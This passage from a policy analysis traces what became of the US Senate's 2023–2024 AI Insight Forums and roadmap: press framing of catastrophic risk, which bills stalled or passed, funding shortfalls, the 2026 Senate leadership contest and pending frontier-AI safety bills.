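Press coverage of the first forum gave a different impression. Bloomberg's headline for *Elon Musk tells senators AI is a double-edged sword* (Edgerton, 2023) ended with the warning that AI could "destroy civilization". The Independent's headline was *Elon Musk warns of 'civilisational risk' posed by AI* (Sankaran, 2023). Gizmodo mocked both extremes in its headline, *The Usual Suspects of Big Tech Claim AI Will Kill Us All*, which continues "or End World Hunger". The New York Times did not mention the risk in its headline, *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Mark Zuckerberg Discuss AI with Lawmakers* (Kang, 2023), but the article's opening sentence included Musk's warning.

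The Associated Press and the Washington Post led instead with the guests' agreement that government should act. Both quoted Raji on present harms, but much further down. Four of the six reports therefore began with catastrophe, and none began with bias or jobs. The sample is small and the choice of articles could have skewed the result, but it supports the complaint that extinction crowded present harms out of the headlines on the day when most people were paying attention.

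Musk's fame probably explains more of this than his subject does. Reporters had come to see him and Zuckerberg, who had recently sparred online over a possible cage fight, and the Post noted that the two sat at opposite ends of the dais. Musk then made the most quotable remark. Without the famous guests, the second forum attracted "far less fanfare and press attention" than the first, according to Axios' *Second Capitol AI forum emphasizes need for funding* (2023), and Tegmark's complaint there drew no comparable coverage.

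Shah's description of a debate "stuck" on existential threats is fair to the headlines of September 2023, but not to the forums that senators and their staff attended that autumn. The third through seventh forums were all about other subjects, and Schumer mentioned doomsday in only one of his five opening statements, to set it aside.

### How much of it reached the roadmap

Catastrophic risk takes up more of the roadmap than of Schumer's speeches. On the strict count, five passages deal with it, or about 5 per cent of the recommendations. Two are about AGI, one is about biological weapons, and two are funding priorities for defence against weapons of mass destruction and dangerous pathogens. On the wider count, the share is 15 per cent, mainly because of the chapter on AI risks.

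Whether that chapter belongs in the count is debatable. It covers testing, open models and rules based on a system's capabilities, all of which AI-safety advocates had asked for attention to. But it never mentions mass deaths or loss of control, and a committee concerned only with unreliable medical software could follow every item in it. It refers to the longer term only once, in a request to consider "short-, medium-, and long-term risks". The chapter on high-impact uses, which deals with discrimination, children's safety and health care, is more than twice as long.

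The roadmap's vocabulary is the clearest sign that the working group kept its distance from catastrophic risk. The words "existential", "extinction", "catastrophic" and "alignment" do not appear in the nineteen pages before the appendix. Five months earlier, Schumer (2023), in *Senator Schumer Closing Statement, Eighth AI Insight Forum*, had called alignment research "key to decreasing existential risk from AI systems". The roadmap instead requested legislation on research into "the risks posed by various AI system capabilities". Alignment research would qualify, but so would much other research, and an official dividing up the money would not know from the text that the senators had wanted alignment in particular. The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group also left out the nuclear-style international agency, and asked only that federal agencies have the authority to pursue agreements with other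 countries.

This is hard to reconcile with Mittelsteadt's view that fear of the apocalypse had too much influence. Hodan Omaar had argued for caution on similar grounds at the eighth forum, urging policymakers to stay clear-eyed about "grandiose, uncertain claims" (Omaar, in *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*). The senators mostly seem to have done so. On AGI they wanted analysis before any policy, which is close to what a sceptic would recommend.

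Mittelsteadt's best evidence is the item on classifying powerful AI systems. If Congress acted on it, it could affect the leading AI companies more than everything in the roadmap about small-business loans and retraining, though it is only 44 words long and a count of words or pages would miss its importance. But the item's rationale is what an adversary might do with an American system, so a senator who thought loss of control was science fiction could still have supported it. Such a senator could also have supported export controls and the money for defence against biological weapons. The parts of the catastrophic-risk agenda that got furthest with the working group were the ones that also made sense as competition with China or ordinary national defence. The roadmap has none of the legal controls on American companies' own most advanced projects that Bengio, Stuart Russell and Malo Bourgon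 had asked for.

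## What Congress did afterwards, and why so little passed

In June 2023, Schumer expected AI legislation within "months". After the first forum that September, he still hoped that a divided Congress could regulate AI (Grisales, 2023, *Sen. Schumer hopes legislation regulating AI can pass a divided Congress*). When the roadmap came out in May 2024, he hoped some laws would pass by the end of the year. That Congress ended in January 2025 without passing any general law on AI.

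### The bills

The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group named six bills in the roadmap and supported legislation on other subjects, such as privacy and intimate images, without naming a bill. The table also includes two election bills that Amy Klobuchar took to the Senate floor. The roadmap did not mention them, but in 2023 Schumer had called elections the most urgent subject.

| Bill | Purpose | What happened |
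| --- | --- | --- |
| Artificial Intelligence Advancement Act (S. 3050) | Study gaps in financial regulation (the part the roadmap supported) | Did not become law, though the defence act of December 2023 included an AI bug bounty programme like the one it proposed |
| CREATE AI Act (S. 2714) | Give researchers shared computing power and data | Committee approved it in July 2024; no vote by the full Senate |
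| Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 4178) | Put the AI Safety Institute on a legal footing | Committee approved it in July 2024; no vote by the full Senate |
| AI Grand Challenges Act (S. 4236) | Offer prizes for AI research | No action after its introduction in May 2024 |
| Workforce DATA Act (S. 2138) | Measure the jobs that automation destroys and creates | Did not become law |
| Small Business Technological Advancement Act (S. 2330) | Let small firms spend federally backed loans on software | Never left committee; the House passed a new version in 2026 |
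| Two election deepfake bills | Ban deceptive AI content about federal candidates; require disclaimers on adverts | Republicans blocked both on the Senate floor in July 2024 |
| Federal privacy law | Limit the data that companies collect | A Senate hearing on the main bill in July 2024; no law in that Congress |
| Take It Down Act | Make it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones | Law since May 2025 |

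Two of the smaller bills barely moved. The American Institute of Physics' tracker page, *AI Grand Challenges Act*, lists nothing after the bill's introduction. The Lobby News' *Small Business Technological Advancement Act* lists nothing after that bill's referral to committee in July 2023. A new version of the second bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Small Business Technological Advancement Act*, would allow loans for business software and cloud computing, as the roadmap had asked.

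The Take It Down Act is the only one of these to become law. Klobuchar and Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican, sponsored it. The Senate passed a first version without objection in December 2024, but the House did not take it up in time, so the sponsors reintroduced it in 2025. The House then passed it 409 to 2, and President Trump signed it. The act also requires websites to remove such images within 48 hours of a victim's request. The roadmap deserves little credit, since it had only supported "consideration" of such a law. The act had an advantage over most AI bills because hardly anyone in either party wanted to defend the conduct it punished.

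A related bill, the DEFIANCE Act, would let victims sue. Schumer said in *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks Supporting Bipartisan AI Legislation* that one Republican blocked it in June 2024. The Senate passed it unanimously the next month, but the House didn't vote on it before the Congress ended.

### What went into the defence act

Late in 2024, Schumer and his allies increasingly described the annual defence authorisation act as the best route for AI legislation. Congress almost always passes it, so members try to attach unrelated bills to it. The act that passed on 18 December 2024 contained nothing that regulated AI companies generally, according to the law firm Mintz's *Congress Passes Defense Bill with AI Provisions* (2024). The provisions Mintz listed did not include the financial study, the workforce statistics or the AI Safety Institute.

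Some parts of the act did resemble the roadmap's national security chapter. A Defense Department council has to work out which AI models would be dangerous in an adversary's hands and how to prevent unauthorised access to them. The working group's item on classifying powerful AI addressed the same risk, though the act stops well short of classification. Congress also directed the Pentagon to expand its high-performance computing for AI, which was among the working group's spending priorities. These provisions applied to a department that Congress already supervises closely and imposed nothing on AI companies.

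### The money

Congress never passed an emergency AI spending bill. CSIS counted roughly $3.3 billion in AI spending for fiscal 2025, the first budget year to begin after the roadmap. That was about a tenth of the $32 billion a year the working group wanted. Some news reports gave the target as $32 billion over three years, but even then the 2025 figure would be less than a third of the annual average. Congress funded most of fiscal 2025 by extending the previous year's budget, which left little room for large new programmes.

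The CREATE AI Act would have done little to close the gap. A House committee approved its own version in September 2024, authorising $430 million a year until fiscal 2030, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2024). An authorisation permits spending but provides no money, so appropriators would still have had to fund it. Full funding would have closed less than 2 per cent of the gap.

Congress did not approve the spending, just as it did not pass most of the bills. The spending had been the working group's clearest request, and both free-market and civil-society critics had attacked it. AI Now's prediction that the money would go to a few large companies was therefore never tested.

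### Whether open meetings would have helped

Hickok and Rotenberg partly blamed the closed forums, which they thought had left the public unaware of the need to act.

The decisive stages came after the forums ended in December 2023 and took place in public, so the closed forums don't explain very well why so little passed. The Senate Commerce Committee held its main vote on AI bills on 31 July 2024. The same day, Klobuchar asked the Senate to pass her two election bills by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and a Republican objected.

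Public attention seems to matter when senators have to vote. In 2025, Republicans put a pause on state AI laws into their budget bill. After weeks of negotiation, the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the pause, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. In a letter to Schumer that August, the liberal advocacy group Demand Progress (2025) took this as evidence that technology companies tend to lose when lawmakers vote "under the full view of the American public". It added that too many good bills had died without a vote, "including under your leadership".

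This is a sharper criticism than Hickok and Rotenberg's, because a majority leader can schedule a vote on a bill but can't make the public care about it. Schumer didn't try to end debate on the election bills. Doing so would have taken days of floor time and needed 60 votes, but the attempt would have made every senator take a position before the election. On 10 December 2024, when he told the Senate that the AI talks had broken down, he was using the floor to confirm two members of the National Labor Relations Board. This was a reasonable choice for a party about to lose its majority, since nominees need only a simple majority, but it shows that AI was a lower priority.

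Children's online safety legislation died in the House even though the Senate had passed it by 91 to 3 in July 2024, according to IAPP. The working group had suggested a similar duty to protect children.

Strong public pressure came in 2026, much of it over data centres. In an NBC exit poll that Hickok and Rotenberg cite, 56 per cent of voters said AI and data centres were crucial to their choice or a major influence on it, and 76 per cent opposed a new data centre in their community. Voters backed restrictions in 46 of 47 local ballot measures. Broadcasting the 2023 forums probably would not have produced this reaction, since none of the nine had data centres as its theme.

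### The charge of stalling

When the roadmap came out, AI Now's two directors, Kak and Myers West, called the forums "a stalling tactic" that had diverted the momentum to regulate into a process dominated by industry. They also warned, correctly, that the window for legislation was "swiftly closing". But the evidence that the forums caused delay is much stronger than the evidence that anyone intended it.

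The CREATE AI Act is the best example of a bill that the forums may have delayed. Martin Heinrich and Mike Rounds, two of the four members of the working group, led the bill, which was introduced in July 2023, before the first of the nine forums. The committee did not approve it until a year later, perhaps because its leaders saw little reason to hurry while the majority leader was still preparing a plan.

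The working group took more than five months after the last forum to publish its 31-page roadmap. Some of that time presumably went to negotiation among four senators from two parties, which any bill would have needed eventually. But the roadmap only advised committees, so negotiation over the bills themselves was still to come.

Kak and Myers West offered no evidence that anyone had planned the delay, though some companies probably welcomed it. Schumer co-sponsored the Future of AI Innovation Act, along with Rounds and Young, and kept asking committees for bills after the roadmap. If he had wanted to prevent legislation, he could have done it with much less effort by leaving AI alone. Kak and Myers West's explanation also fits poorly with 2025 and 2026, when Schumer convened no forums and Congress still didn't pass a general AI law.

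### Schumer's case against the Republicans

On 10 December 2024, Schumer said that he and Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, had agreed to get AI legislation done by the end of the year, and that senators had reached "significant compromises" (U.S. Congress, *Congressional Record*, 2024). He said Senate Republicans "chose to walk away" after their party won the White House and the Senate in November.

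Republicans had a reason to wait. Any bill not passed by January 2025 would have to be reintroduced in the new Congress, when they would control the Senate and its committees. A Republican who disliked part of a compromise could wait a few weeks and write a new one.

But later in the same speech Schumer blamed only a "handful" of Republicans, which is closer to what reporters found. Axios (2024) reported that a few hold-outs, including Cruz, kept several AI measures out of must-pass legislation. Cruz regarded the bills as an extension of the Biden administration's approach to regulation. At a markup he had proposed replacing the Future of AI Innovation Act with a ten-year moratorium on Biden's AI executive order and anything like it. No other senator supported the amendment.

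By custom, negotiators don't add another committee's bill to the defence act unless that committee's chair and senior minority member both agree. Cruz was the senior Republican on Commerce, where many of the AI bills were, so his objection could keep them out.

Many Republicans supported AI legislation. The *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (U.S. Senate, 2024) had four Republican co-sponsors, and Young told Axios that nobody had offered a substantive objection to it. John Thune, who became majority leader in January 2025, had sponsored an AI accountability bill with Klobuchar and others.

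The dates on which the committee reported its AI bills also weaken Schumer's account. After a committee approves a bill, its chair must formally report it before the leader can bring it up in the ordinary way. Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who chaired Commerce, reported the CREATE AI Act on 17 December 2024, according to FastDemocracy's *CREATE AI Act of 2024*. A day later she reported the Future of AI Innovation Act and Thune's bill (U.S. Senate, *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2024*, 2024). This was four and a half months after the committee voted on the first two bills, and a week after Schumer's speech. Such gaps are common, because staff have to finish the amended text and often wait for a cost estimate. Still, neither of the first two bills was on the Senate's calendar before the election, and Republicans did not cause that delay.

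### A late start in an election year

A lack of time is the explanation that best fits the dates. The working group handed its ideas to the committees in mid-May, less than six months before an election, and the committees then lost more time.

Commerce pulled some of the bills, including the CREATE AI Act and the Future of AI Innovation Act, from a markup that same month, according to another 2024 briefing from DLA Piper. It rescheduled the markup several times before voting on 31 July, days before the August recess. The committee approved the Future of AI Innovation Act by voice vote and the CREATE AI Act by 19 votes to 7 (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). It left the main privacy bill, the American Privacy Rights Act, off the agenda. After the recess, senators had only a few weeks in Washington before they went home to campaign.

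The day after the markup, Schumer welcomed the progress on AI legislation, saying that at least five bills, all with bipartisan support, had moved forward in two weeks (*Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks Commending Efforts To Advance Vital Bipartisan Artificial Intelligence Legislation*). The lobbying firm ML Strategies had been more sceptical when the roadmap came out, writing that a comprehensive AI law remained unlikely in that Congress.

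An earlier start would have helped the research and standards bills, which had support in both parties and mainly ran out of time. It would have helped the other bills less. The roadmap contained no agreed text on liability, compulsory testing or privacy, so a committee that began work in January 2024 would still have had to settle the disputes the forums left open. It would also still have faced opposition from Cruz.

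### Republican control in 2025 and 2026

Republicans took control of the Senate in January 2025, Schumer became minority leader, and Cruz became chair of the Commerce Committee. Trump soon rescinded Biden's executive order on AI.

For much of the next two years, Congress fought mainly over whether to stop the states from regulating AI. After the 99 to 1 defeat, technology companies and the White House's AI chief tried again through the defence act, but failed. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said in December 2025 that the act "wasn't the best place" for the idea, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). In mid-2026 Cruz was working on a package of AI bills, but IAPP thought he would probably need the administration's approval before bringing it to his committee. The Associated Press report that WFTV carried in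 November 2026 found that Republicans had focused mostly on innovation and had made no major push for safeguards.

In September 2026 Schumer asked the administration to give all senators a classified briefing. According to the local news site FingerLakes1's *Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China* (2026), he wanted to know how officials test the most advanced models before release, how they keep advanced chips and chip-making equipment from China, and how they would protect hospitals, power grids and other services from AI-enabled cyberattacks. He complained that the testing framework was not public. He did not propose a bill, and as minority leader he could not have brought one to the floor. The roadmap, released when he did control the floor, had asked only for a framework on when testing might be justified.

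### The contest for Senate leader

The November 2026 elections gave Democrats 56 Senate seats from January, and Schumer's record on AI became an issue in his campaign to lead them. John Hickenlooper of Colorado withheld his endorsement and told the Associated Press, "There's a perception that we haven't done anything." His own bill on outside auditing of AI had cleared the Commerce Committee in July 2024 and gone no further.

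Hickenlooper wrote to both candidates on 19 November that the Senate was "acting too slowly". He wanted a "day-one plan" that included independent evaluation of AI systems, defences against cyberattacks and biological threats, and clear rules for holding companies accountable. He also suggested that senators consider a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little human control. His proposed select committee would consist only of senators.

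Schumer's challenger, Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, responded with his own AI plan (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). Van Hollen, who said "the Senate moves like a glacier," wanted a joint committee of both chambers to develop bipartisan legislation and promised to move existing AI bills through the Senate in the meantime. He supported mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies, liability for developers and a ban on recursive self-improvement that could escape human control. He also wanted to restore the Office of Technology Assessment, a group of expert advisers that Congress closed in 1995.

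Schumer had created the working group because AI fits no existing committee. A new committee would address that problem, but it would also take work away from people with the power to resist. Ron Wyden, who is about to chair the Finance Committee, said he would "want to see the specifics". Bernie Sanders backed Van Hollen for leader but did not immediately endorse a new committee. In the House, some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a similar panel, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Schumer had not taken a position on Van Hollen's joint committee.

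His spokeswoman said instead that he was working with the incoming chairs on "comprehensive legislation" so that Democrats could "hit the ground running in January". Much as in 2024, the leader would coordinate and the committees would write the legislation, but this time the committees would have nearly two years before the next election.

Schumer won by 38 votes to 12 in a secret ballot on 1 December. The contest was mainly about whether the party should move left and confront Trump more aggressively, so the result is weak evidence of what Democratic senators want on AI. Afterwards Schumer described the party's task as "costs, chaos, corruption", according to The Korea Times' *Schumer defeats leftist challenge to lead US Senate Democrats* (2026).

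### Bills waiting for the next Congress

The AI measures closest to becoming law in early December 2026 concerned chips. Lau and colleagues reported that members of both parties were trying to use the new defence act to tighten limits on chip sales to China, and that Johnson and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both supported the idea.

Bills on the safety of the most advanced models will have to wait, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce any that Congress has not passed by January. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), from a law firm, describes several:

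- **The FRONTIER Act**, from the California Republican Jay Obernolte, would require incident reports and independent audits. The commerce secretary could suspend a model's development if it posed "an imminent catastrophic risk".
- **The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act**, from Sanders and the Texas Democrat Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency existed to protect the public.
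- **The AI Kill Switch Act**, from the California Democrat Ted Lieu, would make companies keep the ability to shut their systems down, and let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents.

These go far beyond the roadmap. The emergency power in the FRONTIER Act resembles Malo Bourgon's request at the eighth forum for a federal body that could halt a dangerous project. Cruz has shifted as well. In November he told the Associated Press that he hoped the parties would find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk", though he had spent 2024 blocking a bill for the AI Safety Institute.

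Democrats will still need four Republican votes to end a filibuster unless they change the rule, which Schumer said the caucus would discuss at length. Even then, the president could veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Trump has repeatedly said that AI needs little regulation. But on the day of Schumer's re-election, Trump saw room for deals with Democrats on health care and other subjects, according to WPXI's *The Latest*.

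The FRONTIER Act is already running into this problem. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has been rewriting it to expand incident reporting, add audits for recursive self-improvement and override only weaker state laws. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the start of December, and Trahan may go ahead without him. House Democrats have at least 259 seats and can pass the bill on their own, but without the support of Obernolte, its Republican author, it would have a harder time winning four Republican votes in the Senate.
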